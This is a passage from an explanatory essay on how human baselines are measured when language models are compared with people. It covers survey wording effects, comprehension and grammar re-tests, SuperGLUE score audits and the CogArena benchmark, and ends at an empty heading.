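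That last result matters for anyone who uses a model as a simulated respondent. Suppose a pollster tests two wordings on a model to see which is less loaded, trusting the model because its answers have matched past polls. That match is weak evidence that the model will react to new wording as people would. A pretest is meant to find out how people respond, and Pew Research Center calls pretesting essential to questionnaire design, especially for new questions.

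The experiment has weaknesses. Some of the "allow" and "forbid" pairs in the first version of the paper differ in more than the verb, so a model could reasonably answer them differently. The comparison also relies mainly on the direction in which people shifted in earlier studies, so it is a weaker test of whether a model shifts by the right amount. That direction can also depend on the country, as with the "freedom" question.

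The models are also long out of date. A larger experiment in 2025 put World Values Survey questions to nine newer models, with ten kinds of alteration, in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine favoured the last answer option. People do that when they hear a list, but when they read one, as the models do, they tend to favour earlier options. So two years later, models still had a consistent option-order bias, and it was the wrong one for imitating a written survey. These results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

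### What an eight-point shift means

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a survey question 50% of the time, and 58% of the time after a rewording. Whether this makes it unlike people depends on how much the same rewording changes people's answers, which has to be measured in people.

Suppose rewording a question shifts a model's answers by 8 points. If people's answers don't shift at all, the model is reacting to something people ignore, and a simulated survey would show a wording effect that doesn't exist. If people also shift by 8 points in the same direction, the model's shift is no evidence that it is unlike people, and a pollster would want a simulated respondent to behave this way. It would still be worth trying some typos, in case the match is luck. If people shift by 20 points in the same direction, the model is less sensitive to the wording than they are, so it would be wrong to call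 it unusually fragile. It would still be a bad simulated respondent, because it would understate the effect by 12 points. If people shift by 8 points in the opposite direction, the model is wrong by 16 points.

Measuring the human shift takes more people than one might expect. When opinion is evenly split and $n$ people answer each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

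With 100 people per version, the margin of error on the shift is 14 points. An observed human shift of 8 points would be compatible with a true shift anywhere from −6 to 22, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between true shifts of 0, 8 and 20 points. With 1,000 people per version, the margin is 4.4 points, which is small enough to distinguish them.

The human and model shifts also come from different procedures. In a classic wording experiment, each person sees one version of the question, so the human shift is a difference between two groups. A model can answer both versions, so its shift is a difference in how often the same system gives each answer. Even if both shifts are 8 points, the model may not vary in the way that a population of people with different views does.

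### Recent measures of prompt sensitivity

Most measures of prompt sensitivity compare a model with itself. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten alternative versions of each of 12,000 complex instructions. Qwen-plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, responded to all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast graded the responses from 1 to 100, with most of the weight on accuracy and relevance. They defined an instruction's sensitivity as the standard deviation of the grades across its 11 versions.

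Instructions with higher average grades were less sensitive. The fitted line is

$$\text{average grade} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation},$$

which gives an average of about 88 for an instruction with a standard deviation of 5, and about 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and suggest that performance and stability have the same causes. Some of it may be arithmetic, however, because grades stop at 100 and an instruction that averages 98 has less room to vary.

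This measure has no human comparison, and adding one would be hard. Xie and colleagues describe all the rewritten versions as equivalent in meaning, but some insert unrelated background such as historical trivia, and others add hedges such as "roughly". People might also respond differently to these changes, and with good reason. Each version got only one response, so the standard deviation also includes variation that would have appeared if the model had received the same wording 11 times, as well as any inconsistency in the grading.

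Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded medical exam questions by swapping in synonyms or rearranging sentences. The measures include accuracy against the answer key and similarity between responses. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic lung disease in a smoker. After the synonym swap it kept the diagnosis but ignored the required answer format, and after the rearrangement it changed the diagnosis to fluid in the lungs. Only the changed diagnosis would endanger a patient, so a single sensitivity score that counted both changes would be hard to interpret.

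A model's accuracy can also stay the same when its answers change. If it gets 80 out of 100 questions right with each of two wordings, it may have got a different 20 wrong each time, so that 40 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

In Alkaeed's comparison, only models answered the reworded questions, not doctors. The models include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the results can't show how current systems behave. The synonyms also needed more checking. One substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to a patient's chest) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used), which might make a doctor hesitate too.

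### Whether people's instability excuses a model's

Alkaeed holds that it is unacceptable for a medical model to change its diagnosis when the case is reworded. This standard doesn't rely on any assumption about people, because a patient's illness stays the same however the notes are phrased. A model that gives two different diagnoses is therefore wrong at least once. It would be alarming if doctors turned out to be just as unstable, but that wouldn't make both of the model's diagnoses correct.

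How often rewording changes people's answers still matters when deciding whether to use a model in place of a person. If rewording changes 5% of a model's diagnoses and 10% of a doctor's, rejecting the model for instability would leave patients with the less consistent diagnoses. A model that simulates human respondents should instead change its answers when people change theirs, even when those changes look irrational.

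Even a tool should not give the same answer to every rewording of a question. Somebody who asks *roughly* how long a job will take wants a different reply from somebody who asks for an exact schedule, and a model that gave both the same reply would be ignoring part of the request. Pairs like "forbid" and "not allow" are harder, because they are logically equivalent but people interpret them differently. An assistant giving legal information should treat the two alike, since they mean the same in law, but it should take the difference in interpretation into account when helping to draft a referendum question.

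## Experiments that re-test claims that people outperform models

Even when researchers test people, the human score depends on how they set up the test. Several teams have re-tested, with human participants, a reported human advantage or a supposed difference between people and machines. The original claim rarely held up fully, but some of the rebuttals also relied on debatable choices.

### Simple sentences, with and without re-reading

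*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models and 400 people on Prolific with 40 short puzzles about who did what to whom, asking each question three times. The puzzles used common verbs, three or five named people and no negation, to keep the language as simple as possible. People got about 90% right. The models as a group did no better than guessing, although GPT-4 reached 83%. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

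Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, doubted that people found the puzzles simple. They gave the puzzles to 120 new people on Prolific. Half saw the statement and the question on one page, as in the original study. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

| Who answered, in one word | Correct answers |
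|---|---|
| o1-mini | 100% |
| People in the original study | about 90% |
| People who could re-read | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| People who could not re-read | 73.0% |

When people could not re-read, they scored 12 points lower and fell behind both GPT-4 and Falcon. But Falcon led them by only about one question in 40, and GPT-4 led by about three.

The new participants also did worse than the original ones when they could re-read. The published version of the study, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), blames two trivial attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which the original study supposedly counted towards people's scores. Dentella and colleagues state that they left these checks out. Including them would have made little difference anyway. They made up about 5% of the questions, so even if everybody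 got them right, they would raise a score of 85.2% only to

$$0.95 \times 85.2\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 85.9\%.$$

Practice might explain more of the gap, since the original participants answered every question three times and the new ones didn't repeat any.

One puzzle shows why people find these questions harder than they look. Cleo kisses Alice, and Mary kisses both Cleo and Alice. The puzzle describes some of this in the passive ("Alice was kissed by Mary") and then asks, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The official answer is "no", because the text never mentions anyone kissing Mary. Strictly, the text leaves the matter open, so a reader has to assume either that Cleo or Alice kissed Mary back ("yes") or that the text mentions every kiss ("no").

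The first assumption is reasonable in ordinary conversation, because people who kiss, hug or greet somebody often get the same in return, but the second is the usual one in a puzzle. Such actions appear in 40% of the questions. In the original study and in both new conditions, people made more mistakes on these questions than on the others, and so did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that some people may read "kiss" as mutual. Some of the errors by both people and models are therefore disagreements about what the question means.

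### Whether people should be able to look back

Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without re-reading because, they argue, people normally take in language once, in order, and look back mainly when they haven't understood. They distinguish ordinary comprehension from scanning a statement for the answer to a question, which they regard as problem-solving.

However, as Rakshit and colleagues accept, a model has the whole text available when it answers, so a matched comparison would let people see the text too. In that comparison, people still beat GPT-4 and Falcon. The original finding therefore holds for these models, though people's lead over GPT-4 shrinks from about nine points to four. This seems the fairer test of who answers better, because text normally stays on the page, and a reader who has forgotten which of five people hugged Donna may still have understood the sentence.

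The version without re-reading is more useful for checking another claim by Dentella and colleagues, that people understand language easily. If understanding were effortless even for sentences like these, people should have scored above 73% after one reading. The choice of version no longer affects the ranking for newer models, because o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every puzzle correctly and so beat the average person in both. Dentella and colleagues also pointed out that 51 of their 400 participants made no mistakes, while GPT-4 made some, but the newer models now match those participants.

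Other comparisons restrict people's reading much more severely. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, the man at first seems to be hunting the deer. People saw each word on its own for 0.4 seconds, then had five seconds to answer a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" On average, they answered 37.0% of these questions correctly, including questions about sentences reordered so that they don't mislead. The best model, o1-preview, got 78%.

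The models had the full sentence, no time limit and several worked examples, whereas people had two practice items, so the 41-point gap can't show that o1-preview reads better than people. The scoring also makes the gap harder to interpret. Amouyal and colleagues counted "no" as right and "yes" as wrong, but noted that the accurate answer about the deer is "not necessarily". The man may well have been hunting that deer. The experiment gives better evidence about which sentences are hard, because people and models tended to struggle with the same kinds. For example, both did worse when the wrong reading was plausible, as it is with a deer but not with a child.

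### Marking longer answers

In half of their tests, Dentella and colleagues let the models answer at any length, then marked the replies as right or wrong. People could also write as much as they liked, but they all gave one-word answers, so any mistakes in marking the longer replies would affect only the models' scores.

The markers made some plain mistakes. In one puzzle, Molly laughed at Andrew, and the question was whether anybody laughed at him. Falcon answered yes, Molly did, which matched the official answer, but the markers recorded it as wrong. In another case, a model replied that the text didn't give enough information to tell whether Molly had hugged John. The official answer was "no", and the markers counted the reply as an error, even though their own rule was to accept replies that contained no clear error and didn't give the answer directly.

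Goldberg and colleagues first had two people re-mark the replies. For the published version they recruited 350 new participants to judge 840 replies, and overruled the original mark only when at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. By this standard, 191 replies marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong. If both corrections stand, the models' accuracy on longer answers rises by

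$$\frac{191-54}{840} \approx 16 \text{ percentage points}.$$

By the same 80% standard, the judges confirmed the original mark for only 32.7% of replies and reached no clear verdict on about 38%. Marking the replies also required understanding the puzzles, which people often get wrong. The new marks are good evidence that the original ones were unreliable, but weaker evidence of the models' true score.

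Some replies are hard for anyone to mark. Asked about Mary, Mixtral answered "yes" because she had "engaged in kissing activity". Goldberg and colleagues call this a sound justification, which seems generous, because Mixtral didn't suggest that anyone had kissed Mary back and seems to have confused kissing with being kissed. Llama 2 gave the correct answer, "no", but explained that Mary was the recipient of the kisses, so its mark depends on whether the answer or the reasoning is being graded.

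Researchers can avoid marking replies by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the right and wrong answers. Llama-2-70B assigned the right answer a higher probability on every puzzle. This may reveal competence that its written replies don't show, a possibility that Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to take as seriously for models as for people. But researchers can't measure these probabilities in people, and some people who gave the wrong answer may have leaned towards the right one. Llama's 100% therefore shouldn't be compared with people's 85%.

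### Answer keys that ordinary readers reject

Dentella and colleagues opened their paper with ten test sentences, most of which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had misjudged. They took the correct answers from linguistic analysis and reported no human judgements. Goldberg and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven of these sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical).

| Sentence | Official answer | People's average rating |
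|---|---|---|
| Dogs dogs dog dogs. | Grammatical | 2.08 |
| Fish fishermen catch eat worms. | Grammatical | 2.19 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | Ungrammatical | 4.71 |
| The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria. | Ungrammatical | 3.76 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | Ungrammatical | 4.85 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | Grammatical | 1.44 |
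| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | Ungrammatical | 1.71 |

Goldberg and colleagues report that people contradicted the official answer on six of the seven sentences. They counted any rating above 3.5 as "grammatical", but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. With a cut-off of 4, people agree with the official answer on the sentence about the village, and the number of contradictions falls to five.

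The answer key also seems to contain a mistake. "Fish fishermen catch eat worms" means that fish that fishermen catch eat worms. Dentella and colleagues give the sentence about dogs the same structure, with "dog" as a verb meaning "to follow", but the structure needs five words and the printed sentence has four. A correct version is "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", meaning that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Unless the missing word is only a printing error, the participants who rejected the sentence were right.

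For the other sentences, the answer key can be correct even though people disagree with it. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until you try to work out what it compares. Dentella and colleagues argue that people can process such sentences correctly once they reflect, and the ratings don't test what people would say after thinking it over or hearing an explanation. But if people make the same error as a model, that error isn't evidence that the model is unlike people. Under the lower cut-off, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 judged five of the seven sentences as people did.

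Prompting can also change which standard a model applies. When Rakshit and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an expert in the school of linguistics that the key follows, it matched the key on five of seven new sentences of the same types. When they told it to answer as a linguist who studies how people use language, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. Seven sentences are too few to make that correlation strong evidence. Still, a researcher who doesn't specify the standard may mistake the model's choice of standard for a lack of ability.

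### A dispute over eighty sentences

An earlier grammar test led to a longer argument. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. The models answered "yes" about 75% of the time, although half the sentences were ungrammatical according to the answer key. They were right only 57% of the time, and they changed their answers when asked again. The 80 human participants were more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and more consistent.

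People and models saw the same question, but only people were told to press C for correct or N for incorrect. The models answered freely, and the researchers classified their replies. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, gave the models the full prompt, including the C-or-N instruction. The bias towards "yes" then disappeared in three of the four models. The two older models still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original answer key.

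That last result reflects a change of models as well as a change of prompt, because the original study hadn't tested GPT-4. It also relies on an answer key that Hu and colleagues dispute. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" is ungrammatical according to the key, but 43% of people accepted sentences of this type. Some people also accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which the key counts as an error. If these people speak a different variety of English, the key understates how well they know their own language, and a model can outscore them partly because its judgments about adverbs match those of linguists.

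Hu and colleagues also paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and checked which version a model assigned a higher probability. The models assigned the grammatical version a higher probability nearly every time, except for sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, which people judged correctly only 47.1% of the time. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that applying different standards to people and models leads to overestimating AI performance.

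That objection has merit for the paired sentences. People judged one sentence at a time, and a model could rank every pair correctly without being able to judge sentences individually. A long grammatical sentence with rare words can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one, so there may be no probability threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The pairs are a reasonable test of whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical rule, but they don't match the human task. The C-or-N test matches it much better.

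### Logic with believable and unbelievable content

Critics also claim that language models don't really reason, because their success depends on what a problem is about. This criticism assumes that real reasoning, as people do it, depends only on a problem's logical form. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on newly written logic problems, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

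In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then ...". Both usually accepted the premise and concluded that seas are smaller than puddles. The absurdity of the premise had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

It mattered much more for syllogisms, in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two statements. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the people who write essays might all be non-students, but this mistake can be easy to miss. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" makes it obvious. People and models both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. The same individual problems also tended to be difficult for both, and models were generally less confident on the problems that took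 people longer.

The last task was the Wason selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. People often choose D and 3 instead. They do better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that people who drink alcohol must be at least 21.

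Overall, the participants weren't significantly better than chance at this task, even after the researchers offered a bonus for correct answers. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Models generally did better than people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. Earlier research found that even academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version less than half the time. A model that fails when the content is unfamiliar therefore behaves much as people do.

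People and models with similar scores sometimes made different mistakes. People were more likely to choose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card that the rule doesn't cover, such as F. Some models' mistakes looked more like people's under a simpler method of turning the models' probabilities into answers. Lampinen and colleagues also made everybody choose exactly two cards, so somebody who wanted to turn over only the D had to add another.

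The models in this study are old, and newer ones may be less like people on the Wason task because they make fewer mistakes. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a Wason task in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models beat the human control group in every case except ChatGPT in Russian.

### Images that supposedly mean nothing to people

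Image classifiers label some meaningless-looking images as familiar objects. For years, researchers treated this as proof that people and machines see differently, and they described some of the images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* by showing the images to people.

In the first experiment, people saw 48 such images, each with the classifier's label and a random label from another image. They guessed which label the machine had chosen and were right 74% of the time. In later versions, people chose from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, and 90% did so when the question was "What is this?"

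Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that these percentages are easy to misread. With 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine on one image out of 48 on average. Anybody who matched it on two images therefore counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. By that measure, the share of blindfolded participants who would "agree" with the machine is

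$$P(\text{at least 2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{exactly 1}) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 45\%.$$

Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often the average person chose the machine's label, which was about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on as many as half the images. The description "90% of people agreed" is also accurate, but it gives a very different impression.

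People's agreement with the classifier also depended on which alternative labels they were offered. One image contains a bright orange curve, and the classifier labels it a volcano. If the alternatives are random objects, a person can pick "volcano" just because volcanoes involve something orange. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the images and offered alternatives with similar features, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the volcano. People then chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The classifier assigned its label more than 99% confidence, even though 1,000 labels were available.

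Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this problem by asking people to choose between the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. People still preferred the first choice, about 62% of the time by Dujmović and colleagues' calculation. But a machine's distant second choice isn't necessarily the alternative people would find most tempting. Dujmović and colleagues deliberately picked difficult alternatives by eye, so their lower figure isn't a neutral estimate either.

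In a 2018 preprint of their paper, Zhou and Firestone acknowledged that people probably couldn't name the objects without some idea of the options. They argued that the classifier is in a similar position, because it must pick a label and can't indicate that an image merely *resembles* a bagel. They also doubted that people could decipher images altered by tiny changes to every pixel, such as a famous photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later found that subtle alterations can influence people as well (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023). It was wrong to assume that such images mean nothing to people, but people don't generally see in them the object named by the classifier's label.

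### How much the design choices mattered

| Design choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the puzzle | Allowed: people score 85.2% | Not allowed: 73.0% |
| Marking the models' longer answers | Original marks | After re-marking: about 16 points higher |
| Who decides what is grammatical | Linguists' key | Ordinary readers reverse five or six of seven answers |
| Form of the models' answers about grammar | Free reply: all three models lean towards "yes" | C or N: one of four models does |
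| Content of the card puzzle | Realistic rule: the slowest people beat chance | Arbitrary rule: they do not |
| Alternative labels for an image | Random: people match the machine 49.8% of the time | Similar objects: 28.5% |

Some of these effects are larger than the differences between people and models that the tests were meant to measure. People who could re-read beat GPT-4 by about four points, a third of the effect of re-reading. A lead that small is weak evidence about who understands language better unless it also appears in other reasonable versions of the test. o1-mini and GPT-5 had perfect scores, and their lead over people depends less on the test's design, at least on these 40 puzzles, because the average person scored lower in every version.

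## Audits of published human scores

Public leaderboards, which rank AI systems by benchmark score, often include a row labelled "human". By 2023 the human row on SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, had fallen to eighth place. Many researchers took rankings like this as proof that AI systems were superhuman at these tasks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, checked where the human scores came from.

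One published human score is 93.6% on RTE, a test of natural language inference. *SuperGLUE* (2019) took this figure from *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), in which Nangia and Bowman had collected it for an older benchmark called GLUE. They gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, and admitted anyone who got at least 65% of the practice right. The score is the accuracy of the majority answer from five workers on each of 500 items, a sixth of the test.

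The SuperGLUE team reused three other human scores and hired crowd workers for the remaining six tasks, admitting only those who did at least as well as the median worker in training. The table shows five of the ten tasks, with the best score among the five leading systems.

| Task | Items people answered | How their answers were combined | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
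| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 100 of 3,245 | Vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (inference) | 500 of 3,000 | Vote of five | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 300 of 1,400 | Average | Not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (reading, with several possible answers) | All 166 | Vote of four | Not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (reading and common sense) | All 10,000 | Not given | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

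The systems answered every item in all ten tasks, while people answered every item in only three. The count of three is uncertain because Declerck and colleagues give two different figures for how many items people answered in one of those tasks.

Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced human scores on ReCoRD. It may have, but people also did worse than models on BoolQ, where they earned over six times as much, and nobody tested whether better pay would have raised the scores.

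The audit counts six tasks on which the best system beat people, but one of these results is doubtful. The task measures whether a system gives the same answer when a pronoun changes gender. The system Vega v2 scored 100, people scored 99.3, and the other four leading systems scored between 92.7 and 96.1. However, *SuperGLUE* warns that a system can score 100 by giving the same answer every time. On a companion test, where guessing scores about 0, Vega scored −0.4. A crude baseline in the SuperGLUE paper, which ignores word order, got exactly the same two scores and was right only half the time, so Vega's 100 is probably not a sign of ability.

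### What 100 questions can show

On BoolQ, people scored 89% and the five leading systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on the human score is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89\times 0.11}{100}}\approx 0.061,$$

or about 6 percentage points. People's score on the full test could plausibly have been anywhere from 83% to 95%, a range that includes all five systems. The published figures therefore can't show that any of them beat people on BoolQ.

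If people had answered all 3,245 questions, the margin of error would have been about 1.1 points, enough to distinguish their score from the best system's, but only just from the weakest system's. An easier solution would have been to compare people and systems on the same 100 questions, so that an unusually hard or easy sample affected both.

People's wins over the systems are uncertain for the same reason. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two alternatives, people got 100 out of 100. The best system scored 99.4%, but someone whose true accuracy is 97% would get a perfect score about one time in 20. The human score on RTE is more certain because it comes from 500 items, but four of the five systems still fall within its margin of about 2 points.

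These margins cover only chance in the choice of questions. A different group of workers might also have scored differently, and a single pooled score doesn't show by how much.

### Averages and votes

WiC is the only task in the table on which people beat the systems, and it's also the only one known to use an average. Four people scored between 79% and 82%, which gave the published 80%. Suppose five such people had voted on each item instead. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

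$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k}\approx 0.205+0.410+0.328\approx 94\%.$$

The same people could therefore be listed on the leaderboard at 80% or 94%, about 2 or 16 points ahead of the best system.

Under the same assumptions, a vote that is right 89% of the time on BoolQ could come from individuals who are each right only about 74% of the time. Declerck and colleagues argue that the benchmarks limit human performance, but voting raises the human score. This makes the score a poor guide to how a typical person would do, especially when the voters come from the better half of the workers who applied.

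In practice, voting helps less than this because people make many of the same mistakes. A badly worded question can mislead all five voters, and an error in the answer key counts against everyone who answers correctly. Suppose all five voters get the same tenth of the items wrong, and each gets eight-ninths of the rest right. Individuals still score 80%, but the vote scores about 89% instead of 94%. If people made all their mistakes on the same items, voting wouldn't help at all.

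Voting can even lower the score when most people disagree with the answer key. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 attendees judged six items from WiC. For one item, they had to decide whether "picture" means the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself or his world". The official answer is no, but 18 of the 25 said yes. If 28% of people give the official answer, a majority vote of five people will match it only about 14% of the time.

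The majority answer differed from the answer key on three of the six items, so majority voting would score 50%, no better than the 52% of individual answers that matched the key. These figures don't show that the published 80% is wrong, because half of the items are also on the audit's list of doubtful items and may be unusually hard to judge.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of the official answers are wrong. In BoolQ, a passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. In MultiRC, the answer key for a passage about forces and motion marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect.

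Declerck and colleagues found these errors by reading through tasks on which people had done suspiciously badly. They don't estimate how common such errors are, so nobody can use their list to correct the human scores. Some of their judgements are also debatable. In one RTE item, a company claims that former employees revealed its trade secrets, and according to the answer key, this doesn't prove that trade secrets were stolen. They class this label as wrong or highly misleading, but the key seems right, because a company's accusation doesn't establish a theft.

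Errors in an answer key should lower human and system scores equally, unless the systems have learned similar errors from their training examples. Nangia and Bowman looked for signs of this by keeping only the items on which all five workers agreed. The average human score across GLUE rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while the score of BERT, a leading language model at the time, rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. This is consistent with unclear labels having lowered human scores more than BERT's. However, some of the difference was inevitable, because answers that five people agree on are more likely to be right than answers chosen by three out of five.

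Better evidence comes from a test of whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. People matched 80.4% of the labels and BERT matched 89.3%, but people had seen 20 examples and BERT had trained on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman couldn't work out a short set of instructions that fitted the labels. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, it scored 77.8%, lower than people. BERT's lead therefore depended on far more practice with the labels. Learning to match them is a real skill, but it isn't obviously a better understanding of questions.

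Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that these systems were superhuman, and no proof that people were still better. The first conclusion may be slightly too strong for ReCoRD, where people answered the whole test and still scored almost 5 points below the systems. That conclusion also concerns specialised systems from around 2022, so it has no bearing on what current models can do.

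### Which people count as human

Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers scored 66.4 on GLUE's grammar test, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. BigBird, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 65.4, which is 1 point below the crowd workers and about 6 below the PhD students.

The crowd workers and PhD students answered different samples of items, so some of the difference between them may be chance. *MSciNLI* (2024), a test of inference between sentences from scientific papers, avoided this problem by giving three experts and three non-experts the same items. The experts did substantially better. With three people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain, but training in a field should help people read its papers.

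Two proposals from 2026 would replace these ad hoc groups with a defined population. Burnell and colleagues would use adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world work relies on knowledge that people usually learn in school, while Romero and colleagues would use everyone alive.

A system could rank very differently against these populations. Suppose half of adults with an upper secondary education can solve an algebra problem, but only a fifth of the world's population can. A system that can solve problems up to this level, and no harder, would be average in the first group and well above average in the second. Burnell and colleagues' population seems more useful for judging whether a system could do ordinary office work, but it would be misleading in a claim about what "humans" can do because it leaves out children and the many adults who never finished school.

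The bigger difference is the evidence each would need. Burnell and colleagues' plan is expensive, but it would collect real answers from the people it describes. Romero and colleagues get estimates from language models almost for free, but the accuracy varied a lot when they checked it by predicting a whole group's results from a subgroup's.

On a set of public reasoning tests, the language models' predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the assumption that everyone would score like the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international maths and science test for schoolchildren, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. They were also worse than the subgroup's unadjusted scores at ranking questions by difficulty. The predictions correlated with the real results at about 0.5 to 0.7, and the unadjusted scores at about 0.83.

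Extrapolating to the whole world should be harder than either check, because in both checks the subgroups were part of the groups they were used to predict. Romero and colleagues also found that errors grew with cultural distance, and they warn that the language models have Western biases. For now, the method seems reasonable for adjusting between similar groups but seems a poor basis for claims about humanity.

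### Baselines borrowed from older studies

Researchers often save money by reusing a human score from an earlier study. This works if the new test is the same as the old one, but small changes to the test can make the old score misleading. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in their own benchmark, which has AI agents take ten psychology experiments in a web browser.

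No human participants have taken CogArena's versions of the experiments. Of the 31 human baselines it uses to score accuracy, Fernandez and colleagues calculated 24 from data released by the original researchers, derived three from statistics in a published paper, and set the other four themselves. Earlier versions of the benchmark used only their own estimates, so the "human" scores were assumptions about how people behave.

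The three derived baselines come from a 2008 study of memory for pictures. Participants saw two pictures and picked the one they had seen before, choosing correctly 87% to 93% of the time depending on how similar the pictures were. CogArena shows one picture at a time and asks whether it is old or new, which is harder because there is no second picture to compare it with. Fernandez and colleagues therefore converted the scores using a standard model of memory, which assumes that people have no bias towards answering "old" or "new". Under the textbook version of this model, someone who picks correctly from 87.6% of pairs would recognise only about 79% of old pictures shown alone.

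That conversion adjusts for the change of question but not for the change of pictures. The original study used photographs, while CogArena uses generated shapes with different colours and patterns. Fernandez and colleagues think the shapes are probably easier to tell apart. If so, people would score above the borrowed baseline on CogArena, and comparing agents with that baseline makes them look better than they should.

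The scoring formula shows how much this could matter. CogArena gives an agent with result $x$ a score of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human results, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. An agent that matches the human mean gets 0.5. If people on the new version would actually average one standard deviation higher, the agent should have got only 0.16.

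Time limits cause a different mismatch. The agents had no time limits, so they could never run out of time on a question. Two of the four baselines that the researchers themselves set are targets for how rarely time should run out, so those two measures were the same in every session.

Borrowed data are safer for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. If people remember word pairs better when the words are similar in meaning, they will probably do so in a slightly different experiment, even if their overall scores change. CogArena tests for patterns like this separately from accuracy. Fernandez and colleagues make no claim about how agents compare with people on the platform, and plan to recruit people for all ten tasks.

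### Rules for reporting

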